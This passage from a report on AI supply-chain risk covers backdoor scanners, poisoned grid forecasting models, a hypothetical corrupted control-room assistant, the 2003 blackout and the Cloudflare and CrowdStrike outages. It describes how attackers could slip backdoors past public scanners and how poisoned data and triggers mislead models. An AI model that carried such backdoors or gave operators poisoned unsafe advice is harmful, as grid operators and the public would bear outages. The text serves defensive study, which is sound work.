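Even the 88% detection rate applies only to attackers who don't run the scanner themselves. The method is public, so a careful attacker would test a model before releasing it. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner caught two of three copies of one small model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so chance alone could decide whether a backdoor escaped detection. The scanner missed five of 41 fixed-phrase models, so an attacker could expect to find one that passes after training about eight.

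An operator could measure a scanner's detection rate on its own model with a blind trial. An independent team would plant backdoors in some copies of the model, and the people running the scanner would not know which copies had backdoors or what kind. If the scanner detected all of 30 varied backdoors, the operator could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 10% of similar backdoors. A trial that included triggers based on meaning and direct edits to the weights would be far more informative than one that repeated the two backdoors from 2024.

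The operator can also test for triggers that the supplier would never encounter. Hu and colleagues used a file path containing a company's name as a trigger, and that company could have set it off by running the agent on copies of its own files, isolated from its real systems. A utility could replay its past data, with its own place names and equipment labels, and set the computer's clock to future dates. The 3/n rule then applies to the inputs that the service really receives, including any trigger among them. It still does not cover a string that the attacker has not yet sent, or conditions that have not yet occurred, such as a wartime pattern of radio interference.

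A scan covers only the file that was scanned, so the operator needs a new scan each time the supplier changes the model. The operator should also compare cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed. Some backdoors will still escape detection, so the operator also has to limit what the model can do in operation.

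## Tampered forecasts and advice in an electricity control room

Grid operators already plan for equipment failures and wrong forecasts, which gives them some protection against a poisoned model. In simulations, poisoned forecasts mostly made a local grid more expensive to run. The outcome could be worse if operators don't realise anything is wrong while the grid approaches collapse. This happened before the North American blackout of 2003, an accident that did not involve AI.

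### Keeping supply equal to demand

Grids store little electricity, so power stations and batteries have to match what customers use from second to second. Operators judge the balance between supply and demand by the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. Devices on the turbines respond within seconds by letting in more steam, gas or water, and a computer in the control centre then adjusts the output of selected plants.

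These corrections work only if enough plants are running. Some take many hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to run, using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. They revise the plan as newer forecasts arrive.

Operators also hold reserves and run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single large component, such as a power station or a major line. Engineers call this the N−1 rule. A program called a state estimator works out conditions across the network from thousands of measurements. Other software then simulates the loss of each important component in turn. If losing one line would overload another, operators adjust power flows in advance.

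As a last resort, operators disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, which is called load shedding. Automatic devices do the same if the grid's frequency falls too far.

### What AI does in control rooms

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in the control room. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages power for more than 27 million customers. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning models that predict how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use over the next two hours, day and week. The main forecast averages seven models, and another model adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but not the effect of false records that all the models were trained on.

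ERCOT is also developing a detector for abnormal market prices. ERCOT found that most abnormal prices came from wrong data entering the program that sets power plants' output, and that some could go unnoticed for more than six months. Bad data can evidently persist in a control centre even when no attacker is hiding it.

Language models have a newer role as advisers. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot at California's grid operator in which an assistant checks requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. The assistant looks for anomalies, identifies the parts of the grid an outage would affect and recommends next steps, but operators make the final decision. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a page from the assistant's supplier, OATI, describes a 2026 panel that included California's grid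 operator and discussed what was already running in control rooms.

Direct control by AI is rarer. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, covers AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. According to the guidance, language models typically work in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the control network. Some modern industrial controllers, however, run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or maintaining a safe state.

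Operators may also acquire AI as part of other products. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* examines how vendors are adding AI to software for grid control, energy management and outages. ERCOT lists emergency advice from language models, including advice on when to shed load, as a possible future use. None of these organisations reports letting a language model operate the grid's switches directly.

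### When a forecast is 6% too low

Suppose demand will reach 20,000 megawatts (MW) one evening, but a poisoned model forecasts 18,800 MW, which is 6% too low. The operator schedules enough plants to meet the forecast and keeps another 1,000 MW in reserve.

unscheduled demand = 20,000 × 0.06 = 1,200 MW

shortfall = 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 MW

The operator has to disconnect 200 MW of demand, or 1% of the total, unless a later forecast reveals the error in time. With a few hours' warning, the operator could start another plant, import power or pay factories to use less. If the area has 10 million people and the cuts fall evenly, about 100,000 would be without power at any one time. The operator could rotate the cuts to keep each outage short.

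The reserve can cover an error of up to 5%, but even a smaller error leaves less reserve for other failures. If the forecast is 4% too low, the operator uses 800 MW of the reserve and disconnects nobody. If a 1,000 MW power station then fails, only 200 MW of reserve is left, and the operator has to cut off 800 MW of demand.

An attacker would therefore do most damage on a day when the grid has little spare capacity. The attack would also work only if later forecasts didn't correct the error. They could repeat it if they come from the same poisoned model and the trigger is still in its input.

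### Simulated attacks on forecasts and monitoring

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such a backdoor on four standard models of local distribution networks, with 13 to 123 connection points. The simulated attacker could alter the training data and see the outputs of the forecasting model and the scheduling program, but had no access to the forecasting model's internal design. To activate the backdoor, the attacker also had to insert a trigger into the recent readings the model used for its forecast. The model then gave a false forecast of solar power and other local resources for part of the next day.

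The researchers tested changes of up to 30% to find the hours in which a forecast error would do the most harm. They based the false forecast on patterns from real data, then ran the resulting plan against the true figures. The table gives averages across the four networks.

| Task | Result worse than the best possible: clean model | Backdoored model | Voltages outside limits: clean model | Backdoored model |
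|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Scheduling power and storage | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

For the scheduling tasks, the first two columns of results mainly reflect higher operating costs. For voltage control, they reflect energy lost in the wires and penalties for bad voltages. The backdoor made these results much worse, but on average more than 99% of voltages stayed within limits.

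In one detailed case, the severity of the attack's effects depended on whether the operator could make an ordinary correction. The model overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not store enough energy for the evening, when many electric cars were charging. If the operator could restrict charging immediately, the attack interrupted charging and raised costs. If not, the scheduling program could find no plan that kept the network within its limits. This does not prove a blackout would follow, because a real operator could disconnect customers or take other steps outside the program.

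The backdoor was also hard to notice. On the 33-point network, the average squared error of ordinary forecasts rose only from 0.046 to 0.050. Two anomaly detectors were little better than chance at identifying the poisoned data, perhaps because the attack used realistic patterns.

Earlier experiments on larger grids tampered with a forecast's inputs rather than its training. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) altered the temperatures that a demand model received from online weather services. They could push the forecast up or down without knowing how the model or the grid worked. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that false inputs would probably force load shedding on a test grid with 14 connection points. On a grid with 118, attacks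 on a few places threatened the whole system. Operators can stop these attacks by correcting the weather data, but a sufficiently wrong forecast could do the same harm whatever caused the error.

In experiments, researchers have also poisoned models that detect electricity theft and abnormal smart meter readings, according to *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids.

Fewer studies concern models that would replace the scheduling calculation. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, compared how well three designs withstand poisoned training data. They judged each on whether its answers were economical and whether the grid could safely carry them out. The second test matters more for supply because an expensive plan still delivers power.

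### The blackout of 2003

The best-documented case of software misleading people in a control room for hours began on 14 August 2003 at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report. No simulation shows how people behave in that situation.

FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working at 2:14 p.m. General Electric, which supplied the program, later traced the fault to a rare coincidence: two processes had changed the same data at once. The operators received no more warnings and did not know that the program had stopped. At 2:41, the server running it failed. The stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff were automatically notified of the server failures and restarted the machines, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

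The regional coordinator, which monitored several utilities, had a separate problem with its state estimator. An analyst had corrected an error in the program but forgot to turn its automatic runs back on. Missing information about another line then caused further errors, and the program did not produce reliable results until 4:04 p.m.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other companies phoned FirstEnergy about signs of trouble, including a call at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected. The operators had seen no alarm and did not act on the warning.

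Just before 4:06, the loss of another major line started a cascade that nobody could stop. Within about seven minutes, it had spread through parts of eight states and Ontario. More than 500 generating units shut down, and about 50 million people lost power. Parts of the United States had no power for up to four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. In a 2012 study of death records, Anderson and Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

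According to the task force, disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have prevented the cascade, which cut off 61,800 MW. The operators had almost two hours to do this after the alarms stopped, and an hour after the first of the three lines failed, but they saw no reason to because the grid looked healthy to them.

A poisoned alarm model might stay hidden for longer than the 2003 failure, when the failed servers at least alerted the computer staff. A model with a backdoor could run on working servers and report ordinary faults correctly, but raise no alarm for the faults an attacker wanted to conceal.

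### A corrupted control-room assistant

Thapa and colleagues describe how an attacker might mislead operators through an AI assistant instead of an alarm. Their scenario is hypothetical:

1. An electricity company buys an assistant that helps operators diagnose faults, plan maintenance and decide what to do. It looks things up in engineering manuals, fault reports, notes on the grid's layout and advice from equipment suppliers.
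2. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, or an update to the model.
3. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe.
4. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it, because it seems to follow normal procedure.
5. The action changes protection settings or the assumptions used to schedule power plants, which puts neighbouring systems under strain. Other software reuses the same false information, so staff take longer to find the cause.

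The first step is close to current practice. California's pilot assistant also draws on operating procedures and past maintenance requests, and cites them in its answers. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan point out that such citations reduce the risk of a language model inventing facts. Citations would not help if the cited document were itself false, and might make the bad advice more convincing.

The fourth step is less certain. Automation bias makes it plausible, but grid operators often have a check that the doctors in the diagnostic trials lacked. They can simulate a switching action before carrying it out, using equations for how power flows through the network. The simulation should show whether the advice would overload a line, provided its map of the grid is correct. An attacker who corrupted both the assistant's notes and that map could defeat the check. Operators might also skip the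 simulation in an emergency, when they most need it.

Thapa and colleagues propose judging safeguards by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people need to confirm an alert, understand it, get approval and act. In the 2003 blackout, a safeguard that took half an hour could still have worked after the first major line failed, but five minutes would have been too long once the final cascade began.

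An attacker with enough access to corrupt a company's internal documents might be able to attack its equipment directly, and AI is making such attacks easier to plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports a test in which three of ten AI models produced successful plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts. The models did not carry out the plans. But corrupting an assistant is easier to conceal, because an authorised operator would give the harmful command and the company's records would show nothing unusual about who gave it.

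### How far the harm could spread

The harm depends far more on whether a cascade starts than on the size of the original error. If the 200 MW cut in the invented example lasted four hours, 100,000 people would lose a total of 400,000 person-hours of power. If everyone affected by the 2003 blackout had lost power for one day, the total would have been 1.2 billion person-hours, or 3,000 times as much.

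North America has several large grids joined by direct-current links, so a fall in frequency on one does not spread to the others. The 2003 cascade stayed within the eastern grid, and most of that grid kept running. A poisoned model could affect several grids if their operators all used it. But the grids have different plants, weather and reserves, so the same bad forecast might cause a blackout in one region and only extra cost in another. The attacker would also need a trigger that appeared everywhere at once, such as a date.

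How long a blackout lasts depends largely on whether equipment survives. In the 2003 blackout, most lines and power plants disconnected before they suffered serious damage, so operators could restart the grid within days. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Bad advice that leads operators to weaken protection settings could therefore do more lasting harm than a bad forecast, even if it affected fewer places.

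Failures in other services could also prolong a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses in each service, even when the failures are linked, but that one failure can increase the loss from another. Suppose a power cut alone would cost 10 million dollars and a telephone outage alone 4 million. If the telephone outage slows the repair crews and raises the cost of the power cut to 15 million, the total is 19 million, rather than the 14 million estimated by studying each service separately.

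Thapa and colleagues think a poisoned forecast could cause an outage across several systems, but acknowledge that there is little evidence of AI-related failures spreading this way. Only 23 of the sources they reviewed covered such spread, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack or defend.

Even a very large blackout would not by itself threaten humanity's survival. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human control over the future, and argue that widespread infrastructure failure does not establish any of these. Anyone who claims it would lead to extinction has to explain why repair, adaptation and survival in less affected places would all fail. Populations are spread out and live in different conditions, and a slow recovery does not prove permanent loss.

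Their argument does not rule out such outcomes or estimate their probability. But the evidence about grids supports a much lower range of harm. Ordinary software and human errors have caused a regional blackout lasting several days, so an attack could plausibly cause one too. A blackout lasting months across several grids would also need, for example, widespread damage to transformers or repeated failures to restart. Neither the forecasting experiments nor the events of 2003 show how a poisoned model would cause that. A blackout that long would still be a disaster, since hospitals, water pumps and telephones all need power after their backup batteries and fuel run out.

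### Relays, cross-checks and manual operation

The grid's most important protection against bad advice is its protective relays. These devices measure current and voltage on a line or machine and disconnect it within a fraction of a second if they detect a fault. A conventional relay follows settings that engineers chose in advance, so a poisoned forecast cannot change what it does.

But relays protect equipment rather than the supply as a whole. The final cascade in 2003 started when a relay disconnected a line that had no short circuit, because heavy current and low voltage looked like one. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-driven protection devices could reinforce each other's actions and amplify a disturbance. A utility can keep learning models out of its relays and require a second engineer to approve any change to relay settings, including changes recommended by an AI assistant.

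Operators can check a forecast against another one made with a different model and different data. Suppose each forecast normally has an error with a standard deviation of 2% of demand, and that the errors are independent. The gap between the forecasts then has a standard deviation of

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8%

If an operator investigated whenever the main forecast was at least 4% below the other, they would catch tampering that lowered the main forecast by 6% about 76% of the time, with about 29 false alarms a year. A 3% reduction would usually go undetected, but the reserve in the example could cover it. The check would fail if both forecasts used the same false weather data.

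Comparing the forecast with actual demand during the day also helps, but it may expose an error too late. The attack by Chen, Xie and colleagues could leave the morning forecast accurate and change only the hours that mattered most. An operator who discovered the error only at the evening peak might not have time to start another plant.

In 2003, a simpler check would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators to the fault almost immediately. An alarm system can send itself a test alarm every minute, with a separate device that sounds if the test fails to arrive. This check would reveal a stopped program but not a backdoor, so operators would also need simple alarms with fixed limits, such as one that sounds whenever a major line disconnects.

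If staff no longer trust the software, they need to be able to run the grid without it. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours by sending workers to substations to operate the switches by hand. A utility that had removed its manual controls or lost the staff who knew how to use them could not have recovered as quickly. Manual operation is slower and less economical, so it works best as a temporary fallback while engineers replace the faulty system.

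### Official rules

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's direct control unless a person is involved, and to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They also warn that staff may lose manual skills, and recommend training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings.

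Some of their advice limits an attacker's access. Operators should send data out of the control network for AI systems to analyse, rather than give those systems a permanent connection to the network. They should also ask suppliers where AI is built into a product, where the model runs and how to disable it. These steps can stop a compromised model from sending commands directly to equipment, but a person could still act on its bad forecast, so the operator still needs reserves and independent checks.

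The guidance is voluntary and leaves much of the detail to operators. Thapa and colleagues find that high-level principles often do not specify how staff should isolate a suspect model, switch to a fallback or reverse a change while the service keeps running. A grid operator has to turn the principles into procedures that staff practise before an emergency.

North America has had mandatory reliability standards since Congress passed a law in 2005 in response to the 2003 blackout. Separate standards cover the cybersecurity of the main grid. According to a February 2026 commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, almost all of these predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. They can still restrict how operators use it. ERCOT says some definitions in the standards may need revision before it can properly use cloud computing for protected systems, and many machine-learning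 tools depend on the cloud.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act requires measures against data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate, and mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to supervise them.

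These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It is unclear how many control-room models they will cover. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A model that detects dangerous overheating in a transformer would probably qualify. A demand forecaster might not, because it is mainly used to schedule power plants, even though a large enough error could leave people without electricity.

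## Cloudflare's bot classifier, November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file for one of its machine-learning models caused the company's worst outage since 2019. The fault was accidental, but a poisoned file could have reached every machine by the same route. Cloudflare has described in detail what failed and how it changed its systems in response.

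### How the file grew too large

The model is part of a product called Bot Management. It estimates whether a person or an automated program (a bot) sent each request, and website owners use its scores to decide whom to block. To make this estimate, the model uses a list of traits, called features, which it reads from a file. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that a database query generated a new file every five minutes. The network quickly sent each file to every machine so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

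At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of a security improvement. The change let users see a second set of tables with the same columns as the first. The query did not specify which set to read, so it began to list features more than once. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit.

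| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and engineers start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers move the data store and the login service to an older version of the software |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier version |
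| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and confirm that an old one works |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The main failure lasted about three hours by this timeline. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan from December, gives about two hours and ten minutes without explaining the difference.

### A crash and a false score

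Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. The oversized file affected both.

The new proxy crashed. Its programmers had assumed that the file would always load, so the code had no way to continue when it didn't. Visitors saw an error page instead of the website.

The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* explains that real scores run from 1, for a request that almost certainly came from a bot, to 99, for one that almost certainly came from a person. Zero means the model has not scored the request. But scores below 30 normally indicate a bot, so a website with a simple rule to block everything under 30 would have blocked all its visitors. Sites that did not use the scores in their rules were unaffected.

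The old proxy's failure was closer to silent because it produced no errors, but it was still easy to find because every request had the same score. An attacker who poisoned the model would more likely leave ordinary scores unchanged and give high scores only to their own bots.

The zeros also show why it is dangerous to use a number to mean "no answer". A hospital system that recorded missing risk scores as zero would make the opposite mistake and mark every patient without a score as safe.

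### Why engineers suspected an attack

Engineers first thought that an attacker was flooding the network with junk traffic, because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. It did so because the permission change had reached only part of the database. Every five minutes, the query produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part it ran on. Once the change had reached the whole database, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

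Cloudflare's public status page, which ran entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence. This led some engineers to think that someone was attacking both systems. They also knew of a recent series of very large attacks by Aisuru, a group of hijacked devices.

Engineers needed 129 minutes from the first errors to become confident that the file was the trigger, and another 53 minutes to replace it. Diagnosis took about 70% of the three hours. Cloudflare has since required its teams to record changes in a company-wide log, which should make it easier to connect a failure with a recent change. A poisoner could get around the log by making the harmful behaviour start weeks after the change that introduced it.

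### How the failure spread

The same file disabled machines all over the world, which made this a common-cause failure. It then became a cascading failure, because other Cloudflare products relied on the proxy:

- Workers KV, a data store that many other services use, returned errors because requests reached it through the proxy.
- Access, which companies use to check their employees' logins, relied on both the proxy and Workers KV. Most people who tried to log in could not, though those already logged in were unaffected.
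- Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, failed to load. Cloudflare used it on the login page of its own dashboard, so most customers could not log in to change their settings.

At 13:05, engineers moved Workers KV and Access to the old proxy, which had the same fault but where it did less harm. The recovery then caused a backlog of people trying to log in, which overwhelmed the dashboard between 14:40 and 15:30.

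Some customers avoided the outage by redirecting visitors to their own servers. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, dates the first of these changes to about 11:48. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and became available again, but the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Customers who switched also lost Cloudflare's bot filtering, so an attacker could cause an outage to get customers to give up that filtering.

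Some organisations may also have created lasting weaknesses in their hurry to get back online. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo these arrangements.

### Releasing changes in stages

Cloudflare released new software and new models carefully. Cloudflare's *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots* describes running every new model in "shadow mode" first, where it scores live traffic but the scores have no effect. Cloudflare did not take the same care with the feature file because it handled the file as configuration, the settings that control how software behaves. A configuration change could reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

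The same weakness caused another outage on 5 December, before the repairs were ready. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers used an emergency switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The instruction reached the whole network within about a minute and exposed a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. About 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Engineers had often used the switch safely, but never on the type of rule involved here. Emergency switches can evidently cause outages, so they need testing on everything they might have to turn off.

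On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and reverses a harmful change automatically. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, explain how a similar system works at the owner of Facebook:

1. Install the change on a small number of machines and wait for a set time.
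2. Compare their errors, speed and memory use with those of machines that do not have the change. Both groups experience the same daily swings in traffic, so the comparison largely cancels these out.
3. If the difference is too large, restore the old version or pause the release, and notify the service's owner. Otherwise, extend the change to more machines.

A rough calculation shows how much this could have helped in November. Suppose the first stage covers 1% of traffic and the system reverses a bad file after 10 minutes. Measured in minutes of failure across the whole network, the harm is

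0.01 × 10 = 0.1 minutes

The actual failure lasted 182 minutes from the first errors to the main recovery, which is 1,820 times as much. The real advantage would be smaller because the network recovered at times during the outage.

Staged rollout works best for faults that appear quickly. KL and colleagues point out that some problems appear only after hours of traffic, but engineers can't wait indefinitely while other changes queue up. False alarms are another problem, but Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test each check against 30 days of past data before using it.

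Waiting at each stage also delays a model's response to new threats, so new bots have longer to get through. If a new feature file appears every five minutes and each stage takes ten, several versions have to be in progress at once. Cloudflare now considers instant distribution useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes go first to free users and reach the most important groups more slowly. In one week, the company began more than 50 releases this way on Workers, its system for running customers' programs. A hospital group has no free users, but it could start with the site that has the best fallback, such as one with enough pharmacists on duty to check prescriptions by hand.

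### Failing stale, open or closed

When a component fails or receives a file it can't read, a service can keep using the last good version (fail stale), continue without the component (fail open), or refuse requests until the component works again (fail closed).

Cloudflare now prefers to fail stale. If no usable old version exists, each team chooses between the other two options based on whether reduced service is better than none. If the November fault happened again, the websites would stay up. The proxy would reject the new file and keep the old one, or let visitors through without a bot score if it had no old file.

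A later failure at another organisation showed the value of keeping old information. On 5 May 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, published faulty security signatures that made millions of addresses unreachable. Cloudflare reports that its address-lookup service reduced the effect by continuing to supply old answers it had stored.

Failing stale suits information that stays useful for a while. A bot detector using hour-old features would still catch most bots. An old list of authorised employees is more dangerous, because a recently dismissed employee could get back in.

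Failing open is right when stopping the service would do more harm than running it without the check. Cloudflare's email filter did something similar during the November outage, when it lost one source of information about suspicious senders. It became less accurate but kept delivering email. A login system should normally fail closed, because letting everyone in would be worse than locking everyone out for an hour.

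An attacker who makes a bot filter's file unreadable can switch off the protection if the filter fails open, or take the websites down if it fails closed. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that it would probably let customers choose between the two in some cases. A bank might prefer a short outage to a flood of automated login attempts, while a news site might prefer to stay online. Continuing to use the last working file avoids both problems, provided that the attacker has not already tampered with it.

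### Emergency access and circular dependencies

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products. When those products failed, engineers had trouble reaching the tools they needed for the repair. This is a circular dependency, in which a system has to be working before anyone can fix it. Cloudflare had emergency routes around its security, but only a few people could use them, and only for a few tools.

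Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise engineers for 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill across the engineering teams. Without such drills, people may discover only in a crisis that an emergency password has expired or that nobody remembers the procedure.

Emergency access also gives an attacker another way in. A company can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each use and recording it on a separate system. Grid operators and hospitals need similar arrangements. If staff can switch off a suspect model only through a login system that relies on the same supplier, they may be unable to switch it off.

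### Testing the repairs against a deliberate attack

Cloudflare designed its repairs for accidents. But an attacker who tampered with the feature file or the model might make the file unreadable, change it so that one group of bots passes as human, or hide a change that does nothing until a particular date or signal.

| Repair | Unreadable file | Readable file that lets some bots through | Hidden change with a delayed trigger |
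|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the file and keeping the last good one | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Staged rollout with automatic reversal | Confines it to the first stage | Catches it only if the checks measure accuracy on the affected traffic | Misses it if the trigger comes after the rollout |
| Separate customer groups | Confines it to the first group | Confines it only if someone notices in time | Gives no protection once every group has it |
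| Failing open | Keeps websites up without bot scores | Has no effect | Helps only if the change causes a crash |
| Emergency access | Speeds up the repair | Speeds up the repair once someone notices | Speeds up the repair once someone notices |

The repairs would work well against an unreadable file, whether an attacker or a faulty query produced it, but much less well against a file that looks normal.

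An accident during the repair programme showed how much harm a valid-looking instruction can do. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program that was supposed to remove internet addresses awaiting deletion. It sent its request with one value blank, and the server replied with a list of all the addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The program began deleting them and had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The rest were not withdrawn because the program worked through the list gradually. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) observes that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the outage.

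Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, a control that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. This would have limited the damage in February. It would also hinder an attacker who tried to delete everything at once, but not one who changed a few scores.

Staged rollout can catch wrong scores if engineers measure accuracy as well as crashes. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (Means) describes an earlier update that made Cloudflare's detector mistake some people for bots. The update caused no crashes, but Cloudflare was checking the detector's scores on traffic whose origin it already knew, and accuracy fell on home internet connections. It fell in data centres in the same order as they received the update, so engineers identified the cause and reversed the change before it reached most of them.

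Cloudflare also has plenty of data for such comparisons. Means reports that the network handles over 55 million requests a second, so a ten-minute trial on 1% of traffic would cover

55,000,000 × 600 × 0.01 = 330 million requests

With that many requests, the engineers could usually detect even a small change in anything they measure. It is harder to decide what to measure and to get correct answers to compare with. Much of the traffic that Cloudflare treats as known was labelled by a separate detector that uses fixed rules, and the company trains its model on the same kind of labelled data. If an attacker got bots labelled as people in both the training data and the known traffic, the model would learn the mistake and the accuracy check would count it as correct.

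Outsiders have some influence over the training data, because Cloudflare's models learn from the traffic that crosses its network. Experiments on related systems suggest that poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to create a backdoor. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise several kinds of network attack and poisoned a few of its training records. The trigger was an unusual value in one measurement of the traffic, such as its timing. The model classified 28% of the password-guessing attacks that contained the trigger as normal traffic when one training record in 100,000 was poisoned, and all of them when five were. In a related test with two altered measurements, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97% despite the backdoor.

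Spelter and colleagues could usually disable the backdoor by removing the parts of the model that responded most to the trigger and briefly retraining it on clean data. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels they tested, but left it at 26% at the other. They first had to find the trigger by comparing the model with one trained on a small set of trusted data.

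It is uncertain how easily an outsider could plant such a backdoor. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) calls poisoning an intrusion detector challenging, and assumes the attacker can change both the traffic and its labels in the training data. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), however, researchers succeeded by contributing only harmless traffic that they had poisoned, which made up 1% or less of the training data. Neither experiment involved Cloudflare's model, which uses different information and works alongside other detectors.

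Regular retraining makes it harder to compare old and new versions of a model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when traffic is changing, the measurements used to judge a new model are changing too, and the new model may have learned from corrupted data. A check loose enough to allow normal change may also miss slow poisoning.

Independent measurements offer a better defence against plausible but false data. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of major outages in a large cloud provider's network. In more than a third of them, the software that routed traffic had received false information about the network, and the existing checks had not caught it. Before one outage, a faulty program left about a third of the available capacity off the network map. The software accepted the map because it passed a check that no region was empty.

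Their system compares such information with readings from the network's equipment. For example, the amount of data that leaves one end of a cable should match the amount that arrives at the other. In simulations, the system detected every case where reported demand was wrong by 5% or more. In four weeks on a live network, it detected the only known false input and raised no false alarms under normal operation.

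A grid operator could use the same approach, because electricity also obeys physical laws that connect one measurement to another. No such law determines whether a website visitor is human, so Cloudflare has to rely on detectors that work in different ways. When the model performed badly on a new version of the web's communication protocol, which its training data had not included, the detector with fixed rules still found the bots.

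## CrowdStrike's faulty update in hospitals, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. It was an accident and no AI model failed, but it shows how much damage one trusted component can do when thousands of organisations run it and receive its updates at the same time. Researchers have measured how many hospitals the outage disrupted. Nobody knows how many patients it hurt, though studies of ransomware attacks allow a rough estimate.

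### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a computer for signs of an intrusion and blocks what it recognises. It uses AI models along with detection rules written by the company's engineers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that the faulty file contained only rules, which are separate from the models. The failure developed in four steps:

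1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule, for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20.
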